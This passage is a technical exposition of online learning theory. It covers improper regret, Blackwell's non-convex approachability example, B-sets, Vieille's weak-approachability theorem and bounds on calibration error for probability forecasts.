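For ordinary regret each φ is constant, since the rival always plays the same action. For swap regret φ moves weight from one expert to another. In both cases φ(x) is an action the learner could have played, which makes the problem *proper*. Dann and colleagues call a problem *improper* if φ(x) may lie outside the learner's action set. They require only that each φ leave at least one of the learner's actions unchanged. Playing that action gives the learner zero regret against φ for the round whatever the losses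 are, so the half-space condition holds and the regret can be kept to order √T.

The baker's game is a small example of the translation. Write the action as x = (p, 1) and the loss vector as ℓ = (1, −q), so that x·ℓ = p − q. Compete with two maps, φ1(x) = (0, 0) and φ2(x) = 2x. The regrets in one round are

x·ℓ − 0 = p − q and x·ℓ − 2x·ℓ = q − p.

These are exactly the two constraints. Neither rival is a legal move, because an action's second coordinate must be 1, and the rivals' second coordinates are 0 and 2. Any algorithm for one problem also works for the other, with the same loss in every run.

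The general construction works similarly. The learner's action consists of its real move p and an arbitrary constraint u′, and its loss is −u′(p, q). The rival for the constraint u plays the same p but replaces u′ with u′ + u, so its loss is lower by u(p, q). Whatever u′ is, the regret against this rival is the total of u(p, q), and the largest regret over all u equals L_T.

This construction does not quite meet the paper's definition. The map for u leaves an action unchanged only if u(p, q) = 0 for every q, whereas in a reachable game the learner may have only u(p, q) ≤ 0. In the baker's game, neither φ1 nor φ2 leaves any action unchanged. The losses are equal regardless, so the translation is exact.

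### Which games are ordinary regret problems in disguise

Some improper problems turn out to be familiar ones. Suppose a learner with three experts cares twice as much about its regret against the first expert as about the rest. Doubling that constraint gives a rival φ1(p) = (2 − p1, −p2, −p3), which holds negative weights. For p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) it plays (1.5, −0.3, −0.2). But the learner can double all the losses instead and compare itself with

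- a rival who always follows the first expert, and
- for each other expert, a rival who moves half the learner's weight to that expert and leaves the rest where it is.

All the rivals now play legal weights, and the regrets are unchanged. Dann and colleagues prove that this works for any positive importance weights. They also prove that if the weights are unequal, no linear change of actions and losses turns the problem into one with constant rivals.

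The comparison allows only linear changes because, without this restriction, one could compute the loss of any algorithm and then construct an algorithm with the same loss for an unrelated problem. The comparison would then be meaningless.

Some games are not proper regret problems under any linear change. For experts' weights, every proper problem has a loss vector that makes all the regrets 0 whatever the learner plays, namely the one that charges every expert the same. A linear change turns this vector into another one with the same property, so every disguised version must have one too. Dann and colleagues give a game with three constraints that has none:

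p2 q1 − p1 q2 ≤ 0, p1 q3 − p3 q1 ≤ 0, p3 q2 − p2 q3 ≤ 0.

The target is reachable because a learner who knew q could choose weights proportional to q and make all three expressions 0. But no nonzero q makes them 0 for every p. Likewise, in the baker's game, no q makes p − q equal to 0 for every p.

A game can pass this test and still have no suitable linear change. Dann and colleagues found such a game by computer search. In it, two rivals move away from one corner of the learner's action set in exactly opposite directions. No two legal moves from a corner are opposite, and a linear change keeps opposite directions opposite. When the learner has finitely many basic moves and finitely many rivals, a linear programme and a randomised check decide whether a suitable change exists.

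### Corners, curves and straight edges

*Approachability, fast and slow* (Perchet and Mannor, 2013) characterises how fast the learner can approach a set, and proves that in some games the average distance shrinks like 1/T, so the total loss stays bounded. Their condition depends on the geometry of the set and properties of the game, and places no restriction on the opponent.

Neither the target nor the moves and losses alone determine whether the total loss grows like √T or stays bounded. The experts problem and the version with a safe move have the same target, the negative orthant, but the total loss grows like √T only in the first. Adding the tolerance of 0.01 to the experts problem changes the target but leaves the moves and losses the same.

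The target's shape matters because of the sideways payoffs. Suppose that in every round the payoff goes just as far outwards as the target allows and also adds one unit sideways to the total payoff.

- If the boundary is a straight edge, a sideways step runs parallel to it and the loss does not change.
- If the target is a disc of radius r, the total payoff may lie up to rt from the centre after t rounds. A sideways step of 1 at that distance lengthens the total by only about 1/(2rt), by Pythagoras' theorem. These amounts add up to about (ln T)/(2r).
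- If the target is a single point, or the average sits just outside a sharp corner, the total is only as long as the loss L itself. The step lengthens it from L to √(L² + 1), which gives √T.

After 10,000 such rounds, the loss is 0 for the straight edge, less than 5 for a disc of radius 1, and 100 for the corner.

Shimkin proves the logarithmic bound for Blackwell's own strategy and any bounded target with a smooth boundary. He measures smoothness by a number κ such that the outward directions at two boundary points differ by at most κ times the distance between the points. For a disc of radius r, κ = 1/r. In round t the average payoff moves by at most a constant times 1/t, and the nearest point of the target moves no further than that. The direction in which the learner defends therefore turns by at most a constant times κ/t. The loss grows in each round by at most a constant times this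 turn, and the sum of 1/t up to T is at most 1 + ln T. Altogether,

L_T ≤ κ M N (1 + ln T),

where M is the largest distance between two payoffs and N the largest distance between a payoff and a point of the target.

At a corner, no such κ exists. The nearest point can stay at the corner while the direction changes, so the proof does not apply to polygons or to the negative orthant. Flat pieces alone do not break the proof, but a bounded target with only flat sides must have corners.

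The pushing game with r = 1 and ρ = 2 has κ = 1, M = 6 and N = 4, so the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 245. Gradient ascent on the constraints gave 400, and the true best loss is at most 1. The smooth boundary only partly explains why the loss can be kept so small, since the learner can also push back.

Shimkin adds that if the learner draws its moves at random, the fast rate is generally lost, because chance adds an error of order 1/√T. The baker avoids this by using only the pure moves 0 and 1.

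### Growth between bounded and √T

One family of games covers the whole range. In each game, the target is the region on and above the graph of a convex function f on the interval from 0 to 1. The learner picks a line that touches the graph without rising above it, or an average of such lines. The opponent picks a number q between 0 and 1, and the payoff is the point on the line at q. The payoff is linear in each player's action, up to a constant. A learner who knew q could land in the target by choosing a line that touches the graph at q, so the target is reachable.

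Let the loss be T times the vertical distance from the average payoff up to the graph. (The straight-line distance differs from this by at most a constant factor as long as f is not too steep.) A simple rule is to choose the line that touches the graph at the average m of the opponent's past numbers. The loss then grows in round t by

t × (height of the graph at the new average − height of the line at the new average),

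and the new average is at most 1/t away from m.

For a straight graph the loss is 0. For the parabola f(x) = x², the gap between the graph and a tangent line at distance s from the point of contact is s². The loss therefore grows by at most t × 1/t² = 1/t in round t, and

L_T ≤ 1 + ln T.

No learner can hold it to a constant. Let the opponent draw a number θ uniformly between 0 and 1, keep it secret, and play q = 1 with probability θ and q = 0 otherwise in every round. A learner who chooses the tangent at x loses (x − θ)² on average, so it has to estimate θ. After n rounds the best estimate has an average squared error of 1/(6(n + 2)). Chance fluctuations in the opponent's average add another 1/6 in total. Every learner's expected loss is thus at least

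(1/6) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T + 1)),

which is more than (ln T)/6. After 10,000 rounds, the best loss lies between 1.6 and 10.3, and it keeps growing without limit. Closing the region off with a smooth arc far above the payoffs turns it into a target of Shimkin's kind, so his logarithm cannot be improved in general.

At the other extreme, f is the V-shaped function |x − 1/2|. The learner picks a slope b between −1 and 1 for a line through the corner. This is the two-expert problem again, with weights (1 − b)/2 and (1 + b)/2, and the best loss is about 0.4√T.

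For functions between the parabola and the V, the best loss grows faster than any logarithm but more slowly than √T. For example, with f(x) = |x − 1/2|^1.75, the simple rule loses at most a constant times t × (1/t)^1.75 = 1/t^0.75 in round t, so its total loss is at most of order T^(1/4). If the opponent flips a fair coin between 0 and 1, every line has an expected height of at most 0, while the opponent's average ends up about 1/√T away from 1/2. The expected loss is then at least of order T × (1/√T)^1.75 = T^(1/8).

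| Graph of f | Growth of the best loss |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 |
| Parabola x² | ln T |
| \|x − 1/2\|^1.75 | between T^(1/8) and T^(1/4) |
| V shape \|x − 1/2\| | √T |

The rate constant is 0 in the first three rows, so it doesn't distinguish them. In this family, if the graph consists of finitely many straight pieces, the loss is 0 when there is no corner and of order √T when there is one, because the opponent can flip a coin whose average lies exactly at the corner.

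Similar rates appear in research on regret, where the curvature is in the learner's own set of actions. *Following the Leader and Fast Rates in Linear Prediction* (Huang, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017) studies the rule that always plays the best action so far. On a set with a curved boundary, the rule's regret is logarithmic if the average loss vector stays away from zero. On a set with flat sides, its expected regret stays bounded when the losses are random. *Projection-Free Optimization on Uniformly Convex Sets* (2020) covers flatter curves, measured by a number s that equals 2 for a disc and grows as the boundary flattens. Under the same condition on the average loss vector, the regret is of order T^(1 − 1/(s − 1)) for s above 2. This is T^(1/3) for s = 2.5 and no better than √T from s = 3 on. For random losses, *Fast Rates in Stochastic Online Convex Optimization* (2024) obtains regret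 below √T on these sets even when s is above 3.

All of these results restrict the opponent. The coin-flipping opponent in the experts problem violates the condition, because its two losses are equal on average and no action has a lasting lead. An opponent free to keep the leading actions level can still force growth of order √T, even when the learner's actions form a disc.

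## Blackwell's target that is neither approachable nor excludable

All the targets so far have been convex, and each was either approachable or excludable. Blackwell also gave a small game with a target that is neither. The learner chooses Out or In, the opponent chooses Left or Right, and the payoffs are

| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays Out** | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
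| **Learner plays In** | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

After any number of rounds, the first coordinate x of the average payoff is the share of rounds in which the learner was In. The second coordinate y is the share of rounds in which the learner was In and the opponent played Right. The target consists of two separate segments:

- A, where x = 1/2 and y is between 0 and 1/4;
- B, where x = 1 and y is between 1/4 and 1.

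The response condition holds. If the opponent plays Right with probability q ≥ 1/4, the learner can always play In and get (1, q), which lies in B. If q ≤ 1/2, the learner can play In half the time and get (1/2, q/2), which lies in A. If the target were convex, this condition would make it approachable.

### A plan for one hundred rounds

A learner that knows the game lasts 100 rounds can finish exactly in the target. It plays In for the first 50 rounds and lets k be the number of times the opponent plays Right.

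- If k ≥ 25, it stays In for the other 50 rounds. Then x = 1, and y is at least 25/100, so the average is in B.
- If k < 25, it plays Out for the other 50 rounds. Then x = 1/2 and y = k/100, so the average is in A.

The same plan works for every even T. For odd T the average ends within 1/(2T) of the target, so T times the distance is never more than 1/2. If only the distance after the final round counts, this target is as easy to reach as the baker's.

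However, the plans for different lengths contradict each other. If the opponent plays Right 20 times in the first 50 rounds, the plan for 100 rounds requires the learner to go Out in round 51, while the plan for 200 rounds requires it to stay In until round 100.

### When the game goes on

No single strategy keeps the average near the target at all late times. *A survey of solution concepts in multicriteria games* (Anand, Shashishekhar and colleagues, 1995) describes an opponent who plays Left whenever x is at least 3/4 and Right otherwise.

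Suppose the average stays within 0.1 of the target from some round N ≥ 4 until a later round t. Then in each of these rounds x is either between 0.4 and 0.6 or at least 0.9. One round changes x by less than 0.3, the gap between these two ranges, so the average cannot cross from one segment to the other, and the opponent keeps playing the same move.

- Near A, the opponent always plays Right. Each round then adds the same amount to both coordinates, so the total of x − y stays what it was at round N, which is at most N. But the average of x − y exceeds 0.1 everywhere within 0.1 of A, so t < 10N.
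- Near B, the opponent always plays Left. The total of y stays at most N, while its average must be at least 0.15, so t < 7N.

A learner who is near the target at round N therefore strays more than 0.1 from it before round 10N, however it plays.

The opponent cannot keep the average away from the target forever either. In the table, the learner has followed the plan for 100 rounds, and the opponent uses the rule above from round 101 on.

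| Round | Learner since the last row | Opponent since the last row | Average (x, y) | Distance to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | In | 30 Left, 20 Right | (1, 0.4) | 0 |
| 75 | Out | anything | (0.67, 0.27) | 0.17 |
| 100 | Out | anything | (0.5, 0.2) | 0 |
| 200 | In | Right | (0.75, 0.6) | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | In | Left | (0.95, 0.12) | 0.14 |
| 1,900 | Out | anything | (0.5, 0.06) | 0 |

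The learner can return to the target again and again against every opponent by restarting the plan in longer and longer phases, as Perchet describes. The first phase lasts 2 rounds, and each later phase k is k times as long as all the earlier ones together, so the phases end at rounds 2, 6, 24, 120, 720 and so on. At the end of each phase, the average payoff over that phase alone is in the target. When phase k ends, the earlier phases make up only 1/(k + 1) of the rounds, and no two payoffs are more than √2 apart, so the overall average is within √2/(k + 1) of the target. The opponent therefore cannot exclude the target.

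### Why convex targets do not have this problem

If the target is convex, a learner can turn plans for fixed lengths into one strategy for every length by playing in blocks and using a good plan for each. This works because the average of points in the target is also in the target. The method fails in Blackwell's game, where the target is not convex. If one block of 100 rounds ends at (0.5, 0.2) in A and the next at (1, 0.4) in B, their average is (0.75, 0.3), which is 0.25 away from the target.

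When the target is convex, not knowing the number of rounds T in advance increases the learner's error bound by only a constant factor. For d constraints of size at most 1, Perchet bounds the average violation after T rounds by 2√((ln d)/T) if the learner knows T. If the learner instead restarts in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds, the bound is (4 + 2√2)√((ln d)/T), about 3.4 times as large.

Rewriting Blackwell's target as linear constraints does not help, because the constraints describe only its convex hull, which contains points outside the target such as (0.75, 0.3). The learner can therefore keep L_T, the loss that Dann and colleagues use, at order √T while the average payoff is far from both segments of the target.

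When each payoff is a single number, every closed set is either approachable or excludable, whether or not it is convex, as Anand and colleagues recount. Let a be the lowest ceiling that the learner can enforce on the average payoff, and b the highest floor. If a ≤ b, the learner can steer the average to any number from a to b, so a target needs to contain only one of those numbers to be approachable. If a > b, the opponent can steer the average to any number from b to a, so the target must contain all of them. A closed set that is neither approachable nor excludable, like Blackwell's, therefore requires payoffs with at least two coordinates.

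### B-sets

Blackwell's sufficient condition for sets that need not be convex uses the same inequality as the projection proof. A closed set S is a *B-set* if, for every possible average payoff z outside S, some nearest point y of S and some learner action p satisfy

(g(p, q) − y)·(z − y) ≤ 0 for every q.

If S has several nearest points, the condition has to hold for only one of them. The projection proof uses convexity only to find such a point, so the learner can approach every B-set with the same bound on the distance.

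Blackwell's target is not a B-set, because the condition fails near the lower end of B and near the upper end of A. At z = (1, 0.1), just below B, the nearest point of the target is (1, 0.25), so the learner needs an action that guarantees y ≥ 0.25, but every action gives y = 0 against Left. At z = (0.45, 0.3), near the upper end of A, the learner needs an action that guarantees x − y ≥ 0.25, but x − y is always 0 against Right.

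Some curved sets do pass. In the diagonal game, where the payoff is (p, q), replace the diagonal by the curve

x = (1 + y²)/2,

which runs from (1/2, 0) to (1, 1). Every line tangent to this curve crosses the unit square from the bottom edge to the top edge. All payoffs with p = 0 therefore lie on or to the left of it, and all payoffs with p = 1 on or to the right. A learner who plays 0 when the average is to the right of the curve, and 1 when it is to the left, satisfies Blackwell's condition.

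This is the baker's rule again, and it works just as well here. Let X and Y be the totals of the two coordinates after t rounds, and let

D = X − (t + Y²/t)/2,

which is t times the horizontal distance from the average to the curve. One more round raises the subtracted term by between 0 and 1, whatever q is. So D falls by at most 1 when the learner plays 0, rises by at most 1 when it plays 1, and stays between −1 and 1. The average is within 1/t of the curve at every round t. The curve contains no straight piece, and the learner cannot hold the average at a single point because the opponent controls y. The learner can thus approach this target even though no convex part of it is approachable.

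When the players randomize their moves, the known guarantees are weaker for B-sets than for convex sets. If payoff vectors have length at most 1, Perchet's general bound puts the probability that the average payoff is ever 0.1 or more from a B-set after round 100,000 at no more than 0.8 per cent. For a convex set, the probability that the average is ever more than 0.107 away over the same rounds is at most about one in ten trillion. The sharper bound relies on the fact that the distance from the expected average to a convex set is never larger than the expected distance from the average to the set.

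### What remains after removing the parts that the learner cannot hold

An approachable set need not be a B-set. If we extend segment B in Blackwell's game down to (1, 0), a learner who always plays In gets every payoff in the target, so the target is approachable. Blackwell's condition still fails near the upper end of segment A, but the learner never uses that segment.

Hou and Spinat proved that a closed set is approachable exactly when it contains a B-set, so an approachable set that is not itself a B-set must contain a smaller one. According to Anand and colleagues, Hou's version works by deleting parts of the target. A part is *insufficient* if, whenever the average comes near it late in the game, the opponent can later drive the average some fixed distance away from the whole target. The target is approachable if and only if something remains after every insufficient part is deleted.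 Nothing remains of Blackwell's target, because an opponent who watches x can drive the average 0.1 away from the target, wherever the average is. In the extended target, A is deleted and the whole side x = 1 remains.

In *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Approachability*, Spinat looks for a smallest approachable set inside the target. Perchet sketches the proof in three steps.

1. If each set in a shrinking family of closed, bounded sets is approachable, so is their intersection. A standard tool of set theory, Zorn's lemma, then gives an approachable subset M that contains no smaller one.
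2. Suppose M is not a B-set. Then at some point e of M the learner cannot stop the opponent from pushing the average outwards in some direction. The opponent has an action q0 such that, if the average is near e at a late round and q0 follows for a suitable further stretch, the average ends up a fixed distance from M whatever the learner does.
3. A learner who approaches M must therefore avoid the neighbourhood of e at late rounds. Without this neighbourhood M is still approachable, so M was not the smallest such set.

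The length of the stretch in step 2 matters. Suppose the average in Blackwell's game is (1, 0.25) after 1,000 rounds, and the opponent plays Left from then on. After 250 rounds of Left, y is 0.2 and x is at least 0.8, so the average is at least 0.05 from both segments. After 1,000 rounds of Left, a learner who went Out throughout would have an average of (0.5, 0.125), which is in A.

Steps 1 to 3 use a slightly weaker definition of "approachable" than Blackwell's, because they let the learner use a different strategy for each tolerance ε, provided that it works at all late rounds. The theorem shows that the two definitions are equivalent, since a set that is approachable in either sense contains a B-set, and Blackwell's strategy then works for every ε. However, Blackwell's example shows that letting the strategy depend on the length of the game does change which sets are approachable.

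### Vieille's theorem for games of known length

Blackwell called a set *weakly approachable* if, for every ε > 0 and every sufficiently large T, the learner has a strategy for the T-round game that brings the final average within ε of the set with high probability. The strategy may depend on T. A set is *weakly excludable* if the opponent can, in the same sense, keep the final average a fixed distance away from it. Blackwell conjectured that every set is one or the other, and Vieille proved it in *Weak Approachability* (1992).

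Vieille's idea is to replace a long game by one in continuous time, a differential game. Shrink the T rounds so that they fill the time from 0 to 1, and let G(t) be the payoff accumulated by time t, divided by T. When T is large, G moves almost smoothly:

G′(t) = g(p(t), q(t)), G(0) = 0.

The learner tries to make the distance from G(1) to the target S small, and the opponent tries to make it large. Let V(t, G) be the final distance under best play from time t and position G. During a short time dt, the players change V by ∇V·g(p, q) dt, where ∇V is the slope of V in the coordinates of G. At each instant they therefore play a game with a single score, so the minimax theorem applies and it does not matter who commits first. This leads to the equation

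∂V/∂t + min over p, max over q of ∇V·g(p, q) = 0, with V(1, G) = dist(G, S).

V usually has kinks where its slope is undefined. In *A differential game on Wasserstein space*, Perchet and Quincampoix (2018) use viscosity solutions, which give such equations a meaning at kinks, to show that a closely related game has a well-defined value. The best distance the learner can guarantee after T rounds tends to v = V(0, 0) as T grows, so the set is weakly approachable if v = 0 and weakly excludable if v > 0. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it does not determine whether the total loss is of order √T when v = 0.

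In Blackwell's game, v = 0. Suppose T = 100 and the learner plays In from the start. Once it has seen 25 Rights, it can guarantee ending in B by playing In for the remaining rounds. Once it has seen 25 Lefts, it can guarantee ending in A by playing In through round 50 and Out after that. By round 49, it must have seen 25 Rights or 25 Lefts.

Shortening A so that it ends at y = 1/8 makes v positive. The response condition still holds, because being In half the time works for q ≤ 1/4 and always being In works for q ≥ 1/4. Suppose the opponent plays Right until the learner has been In for 3/16 of the T rounds, and Left from then on. The final y is at most 3/16, so the average is at least 1/16 below B. If y is less than 3/16, then x = y, and the average is at least 5/16 to the left of A. Otherwise y = 3/16, which is 1/16 above the top of A. The learner therefore loses at least T/16 in every game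 of length T. So for targets that are not convex, the response condition does not guarantee success even when the learner knows T.

### A differential game that never ends

As Soulaimani, Quincampoix and Sorin (2009), in *Repeated Games and Qualitative Differential Games*, connect approachability itself to a differential game of a different kind. Their players control the average payoff instead of the total, and the game has no final time. Measured on a logarithmic clock, where each unit multiplies the number of rounds by e ≈ 2.7, the average x moves according to

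x′ = −x + g(p, q).

The learner aims to keep x inside the target forever. As Soulaimani and colleagues prove that a learner who knows the opponent's action at each instant can keep x inside a set, from every starting point in it, exactly when the set is a B-set. One can therefore test whether a target is approachable by computing its largest B-set, for which numerical methods exist, and checking that it is not empty.

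The logarithmic clock also shows why Blackwell's learner cannot move quickly between the two segments. To get from x = 0.5 to x = 0.95, it must stay In until the game is ten times as long. On this clock that takes about 2.3 units, however late the learner starts.

In this continuous game, the distance to a B-set shrinks like 1/t instead of 1/√t, because the learner reacts to the opponent without delay. In the round-by-round game, the learner sees the opponent's move only after making its own, so the sideways steps of the experts problem can add up.

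Vieille's dichotomy assumes that the learner sees the opponent's moves. Perchet and Quincampoix point out that if the learner receives only partial signals about those moves, some sets are neither weakly approachable nor weakly excludable. They recover the dichotomy for targets defined by the frequencies of the learner's own actions and the signals, both of which it can observe.

In Blackwell's original setting, every convex target is either approachable or excludable, but this can fail when the game can end early. *Approachability of convex sets in generalized quitting games* (2016) studies repeated games in which a player may have a move that stops play and fixes the payoff permanently. In one class of these games, every convex target is weakly approachable or weakly excludable, but a convex target on the number line can be neither approachable nor excludable.

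## Calibrated probability forecasts: reachable targets that cost more than √T

For a fixed game with a reachable convex target, Blackwell's theorem keeps the loss below C√T, where the constant C depends on the game. If a longer horizon requires a larger game, C grows with T, and the loss can grow faster than √T.

In the standard example, a weather forecaster announces a chance of rain every day. The forecasts are *calibrated* if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a forecast of 30 per cent, and likewise for every other forecast. For each value p, let n(p) be the number of days with forecast p and m(p) the number of those days on which it rained. The calibration error is the sum of |m(p) − p·n(p)| over all the values used. If it rains on 15 of 40 days with a forecast of 30 per cent and on 45 of 60 days with a forecast of 80 per cent, the error is |15 − 12| + |45 − 48| = 6.

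Calibrated forecasts may still be uninformative. If it rains every day in the first half of the year and never in the second, a forecaster who always announces 50 per cent has no calibration error (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024, *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*). But a user can safely act on calibrated forecasts. *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) describes a planner who earns $100 from a dry picnic and loses $900 from a wet one, and who should therefore go ahead only when the chance of rain is below 10 per cent. If the planner applies this rule to calibrated forecasts, the average regret tends to zero.

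The forecaster has to randomise, because an opponent who could predict the forecast would make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent. Every forecast would then miss by at least half. Forecasts of the same value would all miss in the same direction, so their errors would not cancel and the total error would be at least T/2. The opponent therefore chooses the weather without seeing that day's random draw.

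### One coordinate for each forecast value

Let the forecaster use only N values p_1, …, p_N, the midpoints of N equal intervals between 0 and 1. With N = 10 these are 5, 15, …, 95 per cent. The learner's mixed action w gives value p_i the probability w_i, and the opponent picks a chance of rain q. The payoff has one coordinate for each value,

u_i = w_i (q − p_i).

The total of u_i is the expected surplus of rain on days with forecast p_i. The calibration error is the sum of the absolute values of the N totals, apart from the effect of the random draws. Abernethy and colleagues use essentially this game, which goes back to a 1999 paper by Dean Foster.

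The target is the set of vectors whose coordinates have absolute values adding up to at most 1/(2N). A learner who knew q would announce the nearest value, which is at most 1/(2N) away, and all the other coordinates would be 0. So the response condition holds and the target is reachable. Written as constraints, it is the list of 2^N inequalities

±u_1 ± u_2 ± … ± u_N ≤ 1/(2N), one for each choice of signs.

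To follow the strategy, the learner needs an action for every direction v with coordinates between −1 and 1. A positive v_i roughly means that it has rained too often after forecast p_i.

- If v_1 ≤ 0, the learner announces p_1. If v_N ≥ 0, it announces p_N.
- Otherwise some neighbours satisfy v_i > 0 ≥ v_{i+1}. The learner randomises between p_i and p_{i+1} with probabilities proportional to |v_{i+1}| and v_i.

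In the second case v_i w_i = −v_{i+1} w_{i+1}, so q cancels and the score is

v·u = v_i w_i (p_{i+1} − p_i) = v_i w_i / N ≤ 1/(2N).

For example, if it has rained too often after forecasts of 35 per cent and too seldom after forecasts of 45 per cent, the forecaster randomises between the two. If it then rains, the surplus at 35 grows if the draw was 35, and the shortfall at 45 shrinks if the draw was 45. On average the two effects almost cancel, whatever the opponent does.

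### √(NT) plus rounding

The gradient-ascent method from the disc example can choose the directions. Here v has length at most √N and no payoff is longer than 1, so the method's regret is at most N/(2η) + ηT/2, which equals √(NT) for η = √(N/T). Its own total score is at most T/(2N) by the calculation above. Hence

calibration error ≤ √(NT) + T/(2N).

The same bound holds for the expected error when the forecaster announces a single random value each day. *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (Mannor and Stoltz, 2009) derives the factor √N differently. Blackwell's bound on the Euclidean distance does not depend on N, because each payoff has few nonzero entries, but converting that distance into a sum of absolute values adds a factor of √N.

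For a million days, the bound is as follows.

| Forecast values N | √(NT) | Rounding T/(2N) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 10 | 3,162 | 50,000 | 53,162 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 31,623 | 500 | 32,123 |

The sum is smallest at N = T^(1/3), where it equals 1.5 T^(2/3). For a million days this means 100 values and an error of order 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

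### A different game for every T

The dichotomy holds for each N separately. With N = 100 values, the loss relative to the target never exceeds 10√T. But the target allows an error of T/200, and no lower target is reachable with these values. If the chance of rain always lies halfway between two neighbouring values, every forecast misses by at least 1/(2N). Perfect calibration on a fixed grid is therefore unreachable, and the loss relative to it grows linearly with slope 1/(2N).

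A finer grid lowers the slope of the linear rounding term but raises the constant in front of √T. With the same 100 forecast values for a billion days, the bound is about 5.3 million, nearly all of it from rounding. With 1,000 values, it is 1.5 million. The rate T^(2/3) comes from choosing a new grid, and therefore a new game, for each T, whereas the theorem applies to a fixed game as T grows.

If the forecaster may announce any number between 0 and 1, the response condition holds even for perfect calibration, because a forecaster who knew q would announce q. But the payoff then has infinitely many coordinates, so the bound √(NT) is infinite.

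The experts problem behaves the same way if the number of experts grows with T. With 2^N experts, exponential weights has regret at most √((T/2) N ln 2), which is about 0.59 T^(2/3) when N = T^(1/3).

### What a calibrated forecaster has to pay

A better forecaster might still achieve √T, but fair coin flips show that none can do better. If the forecaster announces 50 per cent on n days, chance alone contributes about 0.4√n to the error. Spreading T days evenly over k values gives a total error of about k × 0.4√(T/k) = 0.4√(kT), so the forecaster should use few values and the opponent should force it to use many.

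Suppose the opponent moves the chance of rain slowly through T^(1/3) different values. A forecaster who always announced the current chance would have a total calibration error of order T^(2/3). But the forecaster can repair old errors. If it has rained too often after forecasts of 60 per cent and today's chance is 30 per cent, announcing 60 per cent today lowers the surplus by 0.3 on average. Similarly, the forecaster can repair a shortfall of rain at any forecast value below today's chance. The forecaster can't repair surpluses at values below today's chance, or shortfalls at values above it, until the chance moves past those values.

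Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant turned this into a board game in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2020). The board is a row of n cells, one for each forecast value. In each round the opponent picks an empty cell, which stands for the current chance of rain. The forecaster erases the minus signs to its left and the plus signs to its right, then writes a plus (too much rain) or a minus (too little) in the cell. The opponent wants as many signs as possible on the board at the end.

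The opponent can protect every sign by starting in the middle and moving right after a plus and left after a minus. Each move halves the cells still available, so on a board of 1,023 cells the opponent ends with 10 signs. Qiao and Valiant nested small games inside larger ones so that the number of surviving signs grows like a power of n. This gave them a lower bound of order T^0.528 on calibration error, the first above √T.

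Dagan and colleagues let the opponent point again to cells that the forecaster has cleared, and proved that this version of the game determines whether T^(2/3) is optimal. If the opponent could keep a fixed fraction of n signs after n rounds, every forecaster would have an error of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. They showed that at most about n^(1−ε) signs survive, for some ε > 0. This gave the first improvement on the T^(2/3) rate that Foster and Vohra published in 1998. They also raised the lower bound to T^0.54389, using an opponent who ignores the forecasts.

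Dagan and colleagues proved the improvement without giving an explicit exponent. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, obtained the exponent 0.662942288 by showing that at most about n^0.966 signs survive n rounds.

| Bound on the error | Exponent of T | T = 1,000,000, constants left out |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, fair coins | 0.5 | 1,000 |
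| Lower, Qiao and Valiant | 0.528 | 1,470 |
| Lower, Dagan and colleagues | 0.54389 | 1,830 |
| Upper, Dai and Fishelson | 0.66294 | 9,500 |
| Upper, Foster and Vohra | 0.66667 | 10,000 |

The lower bounds prove that calibration really costs more than √T. Where the best exponent lies between 0.54389 and 0.66294 is still open.

The proofs of the two upper bounds below T^(2/3) first assume that the forecaster can see the current chance of rain, then use the minimax theorem to remove that assumption. They show that a good forecaster exists but don't give a fast algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives an efficient one. Its algorithm runs the board-game strategy on estimated chances of rain and adds a Blackwell-style correction to control the difference between the estimates and the actual weather.

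The extra error comes from treating 30 and 31 per cent as unrelated forecasts. Smooth calibration lets a surplus at one value nearly cancel a shortfall at a nearby value. Qiao and Zheng proved in 2024 that a forecaster can keep the smooth calibration error to order √T, and *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) shows that no forecaster can do better.

### More than two outcomes

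With A possible outcomes, such as rain, snow and sun, a forecast is a list of A probabilities, and a grid with spacing ε needs about 1/ε^(A−1) points. Setting the rounding error εT equal to √(T/ε^(A−1)) gives ε = T^(−1/(A+1)) and a total error of T^(A/(A+1)). Mannor and Stoltz prove this rate up to a logarithmic factor.

| Outcomes A | Total error | Days until the average error is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
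| 2 | T^(2/3) | 1,000 |
| 3 | T^(3/4) | 10,000 |
| 10 | T^(10/11) | 10^11 |
| 100 | T^(100/101) | 10^101 |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithms. The number of days grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. For any fixed accuracy ε, Binghui Peng's *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) replaced this exponential growth with a power of the number of outcomes, but the power grows rapidly as ε shrinks. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025), by Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, extended the method to forecasts from any convex set.

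Peng also shows that no algorithm guarantees an error of T^(1−δ) times a fixed power of the dimension, with the same δ > 0 in every dimension. Fishelson and colleagues show that when there are many outcomes, the number of days needed grows exponentially in some power of 1/ε. So in high dimensions the total error can stay close to linear in T for a very long time, even though the target is reachable.

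Fishelson and Mohri improve the upper bounds with a simple algorithm. Every evening the forecaster stores a weighted average of all past outcomes, with weights proportional to 1 for the latest, 1/3 for the one before it, 1/5 for the next and so on, scaled to add up to 1. The next day it draws one of the stored averages at random with the same weights, so recent averages are more likely.

To see why this works, it helps to follow the average stored on day s, which summarises the outcomes up to that day and which the forecaster announces mostly soon afterwards. Its calibration error is roughly the difference between the weather before s and after s, with weights that fall off like 1/distance. These weights give about the same total to distances of 1, of 2 to 3, of 4 to 7 and so on, and a million days contain about 20 such ranges. If the opponent alternates wet and dry spells of 1,000 days,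 the weather before and after s is mostly the same at much shorter distances, and at much longer distances both sides average out to about the same mix of wet and dry. Only a few of the 20 ranges contribute, so the average error shrinks like 1/ln T.

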